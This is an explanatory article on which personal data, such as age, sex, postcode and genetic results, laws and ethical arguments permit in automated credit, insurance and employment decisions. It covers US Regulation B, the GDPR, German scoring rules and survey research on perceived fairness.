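# Which personal data may feed automated decisions: protected attributes, proxies and the limits of anonymisation

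## What does it mean to forbid a piece of personal data in an automated decision?

An automated decision about a person is one that software makes, or largely prepares, from data about that person. Banks use such software to grant loans and set interest rates, employers to sort job applications, and public bodies to decide claims for pensions, housing assistance or unemployment benefit. The United States and the European Union both restrict which personal data, such as race and health, these decisions may use. The restrictions differ in kind, and a company can obey one while breaking another. For example, "Lenders may not use sex" can mean that a lender may not ask for an applicant's sex, or may not guess it, or may not let it affect a score, or may not end up refusing far more women than men.

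### A lender and its model

Suppose a company lends money online to individuals. It holds eight facts about each applicant: income, existing debts, past missed payments, age, first name, postcode, shopping history and bank transactions. Each is an input, meaning a piece of information that a model receives about a person when it scores them.

To build the model, the lender starts with records of, say, 50,000 old loans, each with the borrower's eight inputs and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". Software searches these records for inputs that correlate with default. Borrowers with two missed payments may have defaulted three times as often as borrowers with none, and default may have been somewhat more common in certain postcodes. The software uses these correlations to set a weight for each input, and the resulting formula is the model. When a new applicant fills in the form, the lender runs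 her eight values through the formula and gets a probability, perhaps an 8 per cent chance of default. If the lender's limit is 6 per cent, she gets no loan. US credit rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically".

A model can give weight to postcodes without anyone at the company deciding that it should, because it learns the weight from old cases, along with any faults in those cases. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using its own earlier admission files as examples. The staff behind those files had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias. People also choose what a model predicts.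 An employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late may put poorer people at a disadvantage if they live further from work and depend on bad transport.

### The points at which a rule can apply

The lender collects facts about applicants and may infer others. It trains the model on data about past borrowers, uses it to score new applicants, and may later audit the results by comparing how different groups fared. A rule can apply to any one of these operations. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers them all under the term "processing", which its *Article 4 Definitions* applies to any operation on personal data, from collection onwards. US credit rules treat several of them separately, which makes the differences easier to see.

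Regulation B, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers asking for personal data separately from using it. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender may not ask an applicant about race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless it is running a self-test to check its own compliance and tells the applicant so. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, it may not use the answers to evaluate anyone's creditworthiness. A lender may therefore keep an applicant's sex in its audit file but may not give that information to its scoring model.

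The rules for age are different. The lender may ask for it, and a statistically sound scoring system may use it as a predictor, provided that applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for it. A loan officer who judges applications by hand may consider age only to interpret other information, such as a short employment history in someone who has just left school.

German law can require a lender to hold personal data that its scoring model may not use. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which implements an EU consumer credit directive, added a section 37a on scoring to the country's data protection act. Since 20 November 2026, that section has barred the use of names and addresses in certain automated scores. The 2026 act, as published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), also requires an ordinary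 consumer loan contract to state the borrower's name and address.

Rules on inference are rarer. Regulation B has one, which bars lenders from making assumptions, or using aggregate statistics, about how likely any category of people is to have children. A lender may still ask how many dependants an applicant has, if it does so without regard to sex or marital status. The regulation also restricts questions about marital status but allows others that may reveal it. A lender generally may not ask someone applying alone for an unsecured loan whether they are married, but it may ask whether they pay alimony. The CFPB accepts, in its companion section on requests for information, that the reply may disclose a marriage or a divorce.

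Training is the operation that legal texts are most likely to omit. A model is blind if it does not receive the protected attribute as an input, and aware if it receives it in training, in use or both. The lender could, for instance, give the software the ages of its 50,000 past borrowers during training and then withhold each new applicant's age. Section 37a bars using age to produce a score but has no separate provision on training, so it is debatable whether the German lender may do this.

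### The basic terms, applied to the lender

A **protected attribute** is a trait, such as race, sex or religion, that anti-discrimination law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Each statute has its own list. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) lists ECOA's grounds as sex, race, color, religion, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and having exercised one's rights under consumer credit law. The last two are hardly traits. The original act covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added the other grounds in 1976. Among the lender's eight inputs, age is a protected attribute.

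**Special category data** are personal data about matters such as health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing them unless an exception applies. An example is a note in an applicant's file that she missed two payments because of cancer treatment. The special categories only partly overlap with the lists of protected attributes. Age and sex are not special categories, so the German legislature had to name them separately in section 37a.

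A **proxy** is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives first names as a proxy that works alone and browsing history as one that works in combination with other inputs. Almost anyone could use the lender's column of first names to sort most applicants by sex, and postcode and shopping history together might reveal a good deal about ethnic origin. Deleting the protected attribute therefore leaves much of its information in the table. Some legal texts use the word more narrowly. The official commentary on Regulation B now covers neutral criteria only where someone designed or applied them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour people.

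An **inferred attribute** is a trait that a person did not disclose but that someone estimated from other data. Suppose the lender's software detects vitamins and loose clothing in an applicant's shopping history and adds "pregnant, 80 per cent" to the file. The purchases are the proxy, and the new entry is the inferred attribute. The lender may refuse the loan because of this entry even if it is wrong. Such estimates count as profiling under the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, whose definition includes automated processing to predict someone's health, interests or economic situation.

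**Pseudonymised data** are records in which codes have replaced the direct identifiers, but someone can still link the codes back to people. If the lender sends its 50,000 loan records to an outside analyst with customer numbers in place of names, and keeps the list that matches numbers to names, the records are pseudonymised. **Anonymous data** are data that nobody can link to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. A published table of default rates by region would normally qualify. *The Data Protection Officer's GDPR Handbook* (Korff, 2025) quotes the EU Court of Justice as saying that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if identification would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power". Removing names alone does not make identification that difficult. If only one borrower in a small postcode is 71 and earns 90,000 euros, a neighbour may recognise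 the row. **Re-identification** is linking a record without a name back to the person it describes.

### Rules about inputs, outcomes, purpose and procedure

An input rule limits what a model may receive. The one in Section 37a excludes special category data, age, sex, name, data from the use of social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and addresses. It removes four of the lender's eight inputs (age, first name, account payments, and postcode, which is part of the address). The other four may stay if a recognised statistical method shows that they matter to the prediction, though a shopping history that disclosed an illness would be barred as health data.

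An outcome rule limits how a model's results may differ between groups. Suppose the lender removes every trace of sex from its columns, receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, and approves 600 of the men and 420 of the women. It has complied with an input rule on sex, but an outcome rule would require it to justify the gap of 180, whatever columns it used. An inspector can check the input rule from a list of columns, but checking the outcome rule requires results broken down by sex, so somebody must know or estimate each applicant's sex.

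In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. The nearest EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination. Outcome rules rest on disparate impact, but not every anti-discrimination statute contains an outcome rule. Under the current text of Regulation B, ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", so on the CFPB's reading the gap of 180 would not by itself breach that act.

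Other rules depend on what the lender wants the data for. The EU's consumer credit directive, as summarised by the European Parliament, requires the information in a credit check to be necessary and proportionate to the loan's nature, duration, value and risks. A year of income records might be proportionate for a loan of 20,000 euros but excessive for a pair of shoes bought in instalments. The EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain forms of social scoring, works similarly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, credit scoring based on relevant financial data is not covered by that prohibition if it does not rely on unrelated social data or lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

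Procedural rules regulate the steps around the decision without restricting its inputs. Section 37a also contains some of these. On request, whoever produces the score must disclose the data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential ones, how much the score means and who received it. The applicant may contest the resulting decision and have a human decide.

The type of rule matters because a prohibition that looks absolute may cover only some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Section 37a of the BDSG is an exception to that right, and the list of barred data is one of its conditions. Germany's data protection authorities concluded in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026) that the section applies directly only to such automated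 decisions, and that the GDPR's own exceptions, for decisions necessary to a contract and for explicit consent, remain open. Where a score only informs a human decision, the list does not bind the lender directly, but the lender should take it into account in justifying its processing. However, a score can itself count as the decision if it is decisive for a third party's choice to lend, according to a 2023 Court of Justice ruling summarised by the law firm Heuking (2026).

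In the Bundestag's committee report (2026), the AfD group objected to the German list on the grounds that borrowers would simply consent to the use of barred data to get better terms. This is a serious objection to any input rule with a consent exception, because applicants with the most favourable data have the most reason to consent, and refusing may then look like a bad sign. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, complained instead that the list was too strict, because a ban on address and account data without exceptions would endanger established methods of fraud prevention. A lender may want an address to predict default or to notice that forty applications came from one flat, and a rule that only specifies which data are barred does not distinguish between these uses.

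### Two bodies of law and one column of data

Zuiderveen Borgesius names anti-discrimination law and data protection law as the main legal tools against discriminatory software. Finnish authorities applied both to the lender Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for an online purchase on the basis of his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He was a Finnish speaker in a rural area, and AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that he would have met the company's criteria had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 the national tribunal found direct discrimination on multiple grounds and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. The tribunal objected that the company had not assessed his own financial situation, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*. Separately, Finland's data protection ombudsman ordered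 the company to change how it processed data for credit assessments and to explain the logic of the decision to the man who had complained, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

The two authorities agreed there, but they were addressing different harms. Anti-discrimination law addresses the harm of faring worse than others because of one's sex, origin or religion, so it requires a comparison with somebody who was, or would have been, treated better. Privacy law needs no such comparison, because it is concerned with the facts other people hold about a person and what they do with them. A lender that searches every applicant's pharmacy purchases and treats all applicants alike has invaded their privacy without discriminating between them. If it instead gives women lower scores because of their sex, it has discriminated, even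 if they disclosed their sex openly on the form. Some unfairness falls outside anti-discrimination law. If the lender's model charges more to people who fill in the form after midnight, and they do not belong disproportionately to any protected group, most such statutes do not apply, as Zuiderveen Borgesius points out about the new classes that software can invent.

These starting points lead to different instructions about, for example, a column headed "ethnic origin". Under privacy law, the safest course is not to have the column at all. In its advice on the consumer credit directive, the EU's data protection supervisor recommended an explicit ban on special category data in credit checks (EDPS, 2021). Applying anti-discrimination law requires finding out whether one group fares worse than another, which means someone has to count outcomes by group. The German act of 2026 contains both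 demands. It forbids lenders to disadvantage consumers on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including ethnic origin, and it also forbids them to process any special category data that credit databases may contain.

In the United States, whether a lender may ask applicants about their race depends on the type of loan. If the online lender offers only unsecured personal loans, it may not ask except for a self-test. If it started to offer mortgages to home buyers, it would generally have to ask so that regulators could monitor its lending, but it would still have to keep the answers out of the score.

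## Why should a fact that predicts well ever be off limits?

A lender that keeps race out of its score, or an insurer that ignores a medical test, may predict less accurately as a result. The lost accuracy may hurt customers with favourable data, who miss a discount, or the company, which misjudges more of its risks. Anyone who wants to forbid the use of a predictive fact therefore has to show why a decision should ignore something true and useful.

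Four cases help separate the main arguments. A car insurer charges a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old because young drivers have more accidents. A life insurer wants to see a genetic test result that points to a raised risk of early cancer. Another car insurer bases premiums partly on credit history, because people with poor credit file more claims. A lender scores applicants partly by postcode. Suppose the statistics are sound in all four cases.

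### Equal expected cost, equal price

Insurers can defend such practices by appealing to actuarial fairness, the principle that people with equal expected costs should pay equal prices. A customer's expected cost is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average size. A driver with a 10 per cent chance each year of a claim averaging 5,000 euros has an expected cost of 500 euros, and a driver with a 4 per cent chance has one of 200. If the insurer charges both of them 350 euros, the safer driver subsidises the riskier one by 150 euros a year, and she may reasonably object. If a competitor offers her a price of 200 euros, she will probably leave, and the insurer will have to raise the price for those who remain. Lenders reason similarly about interest rates and default. The principle is also a moral one. As *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) describes it, people rightly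 bear the cost of their own risk.

Nobody can observe one driver's probability of a claim, however. The insurer estimates it by averaging over a group of similar drivers, and the answer depends on the group. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, with these average yearly costs:

| Customers | Low mileage | High mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 50 people, 300 euros each | 50 people, 700 euros each |
| Older | 450 people, 100 euros each | 450 people, 300 euros each |

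A young woman who drives little would pay 230 euros if the insurer pooled everyone, 500 if it grouped customers by age, 120 if it grouped them by mileage, and 300 if it used both. Under each scheme, the insurer collects the 230,000 euros it expects to pay out and charges every group exactly what that group costs.

A defender of actuarial fairness can answer that the insurer should use the finest grouping its data support, which here gives 300. But records of night driving might split the 50 low-mileage young drivers again, and records of braking might split them further. Eventually the groups become too small to average over, and well before then the "fair" price depends on which data the company happened to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises a related point about risk scores by the philosopher Lily Hu. A score may mean the same thing for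 men and women, but unless it is perfectly accurate, it cannot mean the same thing for every group to which those men and women belong.

Actuarial fairness therefore can't be applied until someone has chosen which facts insurers may use, as the EU did when it banned sex-based premiums. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) separates procedural fairness, which it bases on a single formal criterion, from distributive justice. Under that distinction, an insurer could price accurately and follow a fair procedure but still put the heaviest burdens on people who should not carry them.

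### Choice and cause

The most familiar objection to pricing by age or genes is that nobody chooses them. If people should pay only for risks they could have avoided, then neither being 19 nor inheriting a gene variant should raise a premium. The argument is strongest for genes, which last for life, and weaker for age, because most people who pay the young driver's price later stop paying it. Credit history and postcode are partly chosen. Bad credit can come from overspending or from illness, and people choose where to live only among the places they can afford.

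The argument that unchosen traits should be off limits covers both too much and too little. It would rule out quick reflexes, which are largely unchosen, though few people object when an airline requires them in a pilot. It would also leave out religion, which anti-discrimination law protects even though people can change it. The argument works better if we ask what people should have to give up to get a better price, instead of what they could give up. Nobody should have to abandon a faith for a cheaper loan. This version seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which freedoms matter, so the fact that someone did not choose a trait becomes a much weaker reason to exclude it.

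Another argument for excluding a fact is that it may predict the outcome without having any causal bearing on it. The correlation may then be a fluke, and the company cannot explain to a person why she should lose out because of that fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank whose training data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted. The model gives the next applicant named Jamila a lower score, although her name has nothing to do with repayment.

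Testing the model on fresh data would catch most flukes of this kind, so a demand for causes needs a justification beyond accuracy. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman doubt that arbitrariness is wrong in itself. They think it becomes a moral concern when every lender relies on the same faulty pattern and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. A defender of the causal test can reply that a known cause gives the customer something to dispute or change, which matters even when the correlation is reliable.

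The genetic result does very well on this test, because a variant that causes cancer is about as directly linked to early death as anything an insurer will find. Youth does fairly well too, though it partly stands in for inexperience, which the date of a driving licence would measure better. Credit history is disputed. According to Kiviat, when US policymakers questioned its use in car insurance, industry representatives said that a credit score signals personal responsibility. One of her survey respondents, however, could not see how a missed card payment affected anyone's driving. A postcode may matter causally if the main local employer is closing, but much of its predictive power comes from its correlation with income and wealth, which a lender can ask about directly.

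### Injustice already in the facts

Sometimes a fact predicts well because someone was wronged. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, imagines Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. The abuse makes her more likely to die within the year, so an insurer that prices accurately will charge her more for having suffered it. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice, which happens when a decision-maker worsens the harm of an earlier wrong and takes that wrong, or its immediate effects, as its reason for acting. There is a moral reason not to compound injustice, and therefore a reason not to use such a fact.

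Other reasons can outweigh this one. Hellman thinks that an employer may still prefer the better-qualified applicant, even if the other applicant went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded, and that the principle may matter only for candidates near the margin. She thinks the principle should prevail in Amy's case. An insurer that held back alone might lose customers to its competitors, so a law may be necessary, and she notes that many US states have passed one.

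Replacing one input with another may not help. In another example, a Black man named Darnell has a low salary because employers have discriminated against him. A lender that knows this drops salary from its model and uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay and discrimination have probably damaged those too. Hellman concludes only that lenders should be careful, not that they should give up looking for better data. She accepts the best available evidence that injustice caused the correlation, rather than requiring proof, though the reason to avoid an input weakens as the doubt grows.

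Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that Hellman has not found a distinct wrong. Suppose a state decides on early release from prison with a personality test that measures a tendency to violence. One prisoner scores badly because he suffered abuse as a child. The state would use the same test in a world without child abuse, and the abuse plays no part in its reasons. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation. In reply, Hellman kept to her view and suggested that they may simply have different intuitions. This leaves her principle weakest where it is most needed, in scoring models, because most of their inputs are effects of injustice for only some of the people who have them.

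Eidelson's own argument for limiting accurate selection rests on its future effects. When disadvantage follows race or sex, it feeds stereotypes, concentrates poverty within social networks and discourages people from acquiring skills they expect nobody to reward. Accurate selection reproduces this pattern, which is a reason to limit such selection even if no injustice caused the pattern. The case for a limit also depends on the limit's results. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers lost their homes, the stricter criteria might be better for the group as a whole.

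Both arguments count against using postcode in lending, at least in the United States, where housing discrimination helped to determine who lives where. Whether that makes postcode a proxy is a separate question. Both also count against using credit history. Neither helps the young driver much. The person with the gene variant has suffered a misfortune rather than an injustice, and Hellman leaves open whether compounding misfortune is also wrong. Eidelson accepts a general reason not to add burdens to people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, which would cover her more easily. Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?* summarises Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's view that Hellman's examples really show a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. That duty still requires an injustice, so it would not obviously protect someone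 whose only bad luck was genetic.

### Insult and generalisation

If an insurer added one euro a year to Black drivers' premiums, the financial harm would be small, but most people would still find the surcharge outrageous. The argument from demeaning treatment explains why. Decision-makers must treat people as having equal standing, and some classifications, given their history, mark people as inferior. Hellman thinks explicit classification by race or sex is more likely to demean than a neutral rule with unequal effects. In her view, this helps justify why US law is stricter about disparate treatment than about disparate impact.

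But such meanings depend on convention, and a weight hidden among thousands in a model that nobody reads may seem to express nothing at all. Eidelson offers a partial reply: if a company can foresee that people will read its practice as acceptance of an injustice and goes ahead anyway, its choice may be evidence of its attitude. Few people see contempt in a surcharge for young drivers, but using a genetic result may evoke the stigma of hereditary illness, and a poor credit score can amount to calling someone irresponsible. In the United States, scoring by postcode recalls a history of racial exclusion in housing, but it may carry no such meaning elsewhere.

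People also object to paying for what others did, but prediction depends on group averages. A 19-year-old who has never had an accident pays for the accidents of other 19-year-olds. If she has a claim to be judged on her own conduct, her age should not set her price. The same reasoning would exclude accident history, because a driver with two crashes pays the average for drivers with two crashes.

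The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to meet this objection. A company could use finer statistics, so that each group resembles the individual more closely. It could use group averages but also consider how the person has exercised her autonomy, as Eidelson has proposed. Or it could deliberately ignore real differences. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers pose unequal risks, and many people consider this fair because everyone is treated the same. The first two remedies require more personal data, and the last requires less. Of the four cases, the objection is most serious for age and for postcode, which reveals nothing about an applicant's conduct except where she lives. It is weakest for credit history, which records the person's own payments. The genetic result is a fact about one person's body, but an insurer still estimates the risk from data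 about other people.

### Facts from another setting

Kiviat points out that people give their medical history to doctors and their credit history to mortgage brokers, and that most would object if the doctor got the credit history and the broker got the medical history. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the underlying idea contextual integrity. Every social setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what conditions. Sharing information against those norms violates privacy, even if the information is true and was never secret. Medical confidentiality is one such norm, so a genetic result that a patient obtained for treatment should not reach a life insurer without good reason.

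One objection is that norms follow practice. Once insurers have used credit reports for long enough, customers expect it, and the violation seems to vanish because companies persisted in it. Nissenbaum's answer is to judge both new flows of information and old norms by the purposes of the setting. Medicine depends on patients who are willing to take tests, and some will refuse if the result can raise their premiums. That is a strong reason to keep genetic results from insurers. It is less clear which purpose suffers when a car insurer reads a credit file that banks compiled for lending. The argument gives little reason to exclude age, which drivers routinely tell their insurers, or an address on a loan form.

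Contextual integrity also covers only part of what people find unfair. Kiviat notes that someone may not care who sees her credit score and still think it wrong for the score to decide whether she gets a job.

### Where the arguments agree

The table applies each argument to the four cases. Some entries are disputable. For example, the entry for the genetic result in the third row would change to "exclude" if compounding misfortune were as wrong as compounding injustice.

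| Argument | Age, car insurance | Genetic result, life insurance | Credit history, car insurance | Postcode, lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose it | Weakly exclude | Exclude | Mixed | Mixed |
| It has no causal link | Permit | Permit | Mixed | Mixed |
| It compounds injustice | Permit | Permit | Exclude | Exclude |
| It demeans | Permit | Mixed | Mixed | Exclude in the US |
| It judges by the group | Exclude | Mixed | Permit | Exclude |
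| It comes from another setting | Permit | Exclude | Exclude | Permit |
| Actuarial fairness | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

Postcode attracts the most objections, while the objections to age are the weakest. The reasons conflict most over genetic results, because people don't choose their genes, which counts against using them, but genes can help cause the predicted outcome, which counts in favour. A legislator who bars both genetic results and postcodes will need at least two reasons, and each will lead to different exceptions.

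### What people think is fair

Most people have not worked through these arguments, but their judgements follow some of them closely. Kiviat analysed a YouGov survey of 1,095 US adults from February 2019. Respondents rated how fair it was for a car insurer to use each of 16 kinds of data to predict claims, and did the same for a lender predicting late repayment. The five-point scale ran from "very unfair" (1) to "very fair" (5). Respondents were told that the company's statistics showed each kind of data to be predictive. The survey did not cover age or genetic results.

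People's ratings of the same data could differ sharply between lending and car insurance. Some 68 per cent thought it fair for a lender to use a credit score or report, but only 36 per cent thought it fair for a car insurer. For speeding tickets, 33 per cent thought it fair for the lender and 75 per cent for the insurer. Kiviat reports low average ratings for postcode in both settings, 2.37 for lending and 2.58 for car insurance, where 3 is neutral.

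Whether a fact reflected people's choices did not reliably predict how fair respondents thought it was to use. Grocery purchases and browsing history reflect choices, yet they ranked near the bottom with race and sex. In car insurance, grocery purchases averaged 1.70, slightly below race at 1.77. Respondents were deeply split on some inputs. For example, 20 per cent called it very fair for an insurer to use a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, and 19 per cent called it very unfair.

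Respondents who thought a use fair mostly said that the data was logically connected to the outcome. Those who thought it unfair mainly objected that the data lumped together people whose conduct was morally different. One wrote of insurers that track what hours people drive, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." This complaint is narrower than the philosophical one about groups, because these respondents accepted grouping as long as the group made moral sense.

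Kiviat's survey probably made people more favourable by telling them that the data were predictive, and it did not tell them who would end up paying more. That omission seems to matter. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of empirical research, describes a study of pretrial risk assessment in which respondents generally disliked the use of race and gender. Their support rose substantially once they heard that a model using these attributes could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Across six studies of inputs in the review, people cared most about whether a feature was relevant and reliable and whether it caused the outcome. They also judged race and political affiliation less fair to use than age and health.

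Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed people about software that predicts criminal reoffending. They asked respondents to assess each input on eight properties, including relevance, reliability and whether the person had chosen it. The researchers could use those assessments to predict with more than 85 per cent accuracy whether a respondent would call an input fair. Respondents still disagreed considerably about which inputs were fair. Legislators can learn from such surveys which reasons people find persuasive, but a majority's tolerance of an input is weak evidence that the minority it disadvantages have no grounds for complaint.

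### Should the law regulate harm instead?

The difference between lenders and insurers in Kiviat's results suggests that fairness depends more on how data are used than on their type. The legal scholar Daniel Solove draws a similar conclusion for privacy law in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He argues that it is a mistake to single out types of data as sensitive, as Article 9 of the GDPR does with its special categories, because the harm comes from what people do with personal data and can't be judged from the data alone. He proposes that protection should instead be proportionate to the harm and risk of collecting, using and transferring the data.

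Solove also argues that, in practice, a list of sensitive data does not separate dangerous data from harmless data, because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data. If the law counts any data that permit such inferences as sensitive, he concludes, nearly all personal data will likely qualify, given modern analytics. The lender would then have to treat its shopping records like a medical file. If the law ignores inferences, a company can evade the list by inferring the listed facts from other data.

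Defenders of lists can reply that a list is easy to apply before anyone is hurt, whereas a rule about harm requires the company to predict damage that it has an interest in underestimating and that may consist of thousands of slightly higher prices. Lists can also protect people who suffer no measurable harm. If a life insurer reads a confidential test result and then offers the standard price, the patient loses no money, but on Nissenbaum's view the insurer has still violated her privacy. Solove could count such violations as harms, but the law would then need to specify which ones count, and that debate would be much like the present one about which data belong on the list.

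A legislator can combine the two approaches by forbidding particular data for a particular use, as Germany's section 37a does with addresses in credit scores. Such a rule reflects Solove's point about use and remains easy to check, but it does not resolve his point about inference, because a lender that deletes the address may still hold shopping records that show which neighbourhood the applicant lives in.

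## Which personal data do the main laws keep out of automated decisions?

Almost no personal data is banned from every automated decision. A typical ban covers one fact in one kind of decision and lists exceptions, so a lender may have to ignore something that a life insurer can use and a benefits office must check. US federal law has separate statutes for credit, employment, housing and genetic information. The EU's GDPR covers nearly every use of personal data and requires a reason for using each item, with stricter rules for special category data and for decisions made without human involvement.

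### Credit in the United States

Age is the only one of ECOA's nine protected grounds that a scoring model may ordinarily use as a predictor. Regulation B sets four conditions: the lender must base the system on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, build it to evaluate creditworthiness, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and recheck it periodically.

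Under the further rule that protects applicants aged 62 or over, a lender may not give them fewer points for their age than the best-scoring younger group gets, or fewer than its own data support. Suppose the data support 10 points for applicants under 30, 25 for those aged 30 to 45, 40 for those aged 46 to 61, and 30 for those aged 62 or over. The exception allows the lender to use the scores for the three younger groups, even though they count youth against an applicant, but it must give the oldest group at least 40 points. If the data supported 45 points for the oldest group, the lender would have to give them 45.

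A credit scoring system may not use the fact that an applicant's income comes from public assistance, but a loan officer who judges applications by hand may consider, for instance, how long the assistance is likely to continue.

ECOA also lets lenders consider protected attributes in order to help people. According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a for-profit lender may run a special purpose credit programme for people who would probably be refused credit, or get worse terms, under its usual standards. The lender needs a written plan that identifies the group, and may then ask applicants whether they belong to it. The same document, a final rule of April 2026, adds prohibitions and conditions, including that for-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

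### Employment, housing and genetic information

Other federal statutes protect different facts, and each has its own gaps.

| Statute | Decisions | Protected facts | An exception or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII, Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Religion, sex or national origin, if the job genuinely requires it |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Age, from 40 upwards | Age, if the job genuinely requires it |
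| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, among others | Disability | Medical examinations after a job offer, if all new staff in that type of job take one |
| Fair Housing Act | Sales, rentals, home loans | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin, having children in the household | Housing reserved for older people may exclude families with children |
| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Employment, health insurance | Genetic tests, family medical history | No coverage of life, disability or long-term care insurance |

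Title VII lets an employer hire by sex where the job requires it, as when a theatre looks for a woman to play a woman, but it has no such exception for race or color. It also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or to set different pass marks, by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that finds its hiring test unfair to one group must therefore change the test or give it less weight, rather than add points to that group's results.

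The federal rule on genetic information in employment comes closest to an absolute ban. Employers may not use this information to decide whom to hire, dismiss or promote, and there are no exceptions. There are exceptions for acquiring it, such as when a manager overhears that an employee's mother had breast cancer. Federal law allows life insurers to use the same information unless a state forbids it. Since 2020, Florida has forbidden life insurers to use genetic test results unless the applicant already has a diagnosis.

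### State rules that name unusual inputs

State insurance laws sometimes restrict the use of data that no federal anti-discrimination statute mentions. Since July 2020 Michigan has barred car insurers from setting rates by sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, postal zone or credit score. The ban is narrowly worded, so insurers may still charge by territory if the regulator approves, and use information from credit reports to calculate their own insurance scores.

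Colorado's 2021 insurance law, SB 21-169, lists similar inputs without banning them. It covers "external consumer data", which insurers use to supplement traditional underwriting factors. Examples are credit scores, social media habits, purchases, home ownership, education, occupation and court records. Insurers may use all of these as long as the result does not unfairly discriminate by race, religion, sex, disability or several other attributes. The state's implementing regulation requires insurers to keep an inventory of these data and the models that use them, and to supervise both. It first applied to life insurers, in 2023, and has covered car and health insurers since October 2025.

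Colorado also passed a general AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights, but drops the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. The replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. As of December 2026, Colorado has no general AI law in force, but its insurance law still applies.

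### Purpose and necessity under the GDPR

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for a specified purpose and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. If a supermarket collects addresses to deliver groceries and then sells them to a lender for credit scoring, it has to show that the two purposes are compatible, unless its customers consented or a law allows the sale. Article 6 lists the factors to consider, including the link between the purposes, the setting in which people gave the data, and the possible consequences for them. The supermarket would probably fail this test. The GDPR treats research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

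Article 5 of the GDPR also limits data to what is necessary for the purpose, which can exclude facts that no statute lists as sensitive. The French rail company SNCF Connect required online customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". In January 2025 the Court of Justice held that the company did not need this information to carry out the contract, since it could address everyone neutrally.

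Necessity is harder to judge when data is used for prediction. A train ticket works equally well without the customer's title, but a credit score may become slightly more accurate with every piece of data the lender adds. If the lender's purpose is to predict default as accurately as possible, it can call almost any correlated fact necessary. The purpose itself therefore has to be reasonable, and the benefit of using the data has to justify the intrusion.

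The Court of Justice applied such a limit to SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, in December 2023. German courts can release insolvent people from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register showed each release for six months, but SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years. The information was useful to lenders, but the Court held that SCHUFA could not keep it longer than the public register did. The release was meant to let people take part in economic life again, and a longer record would have undermined that purpose.

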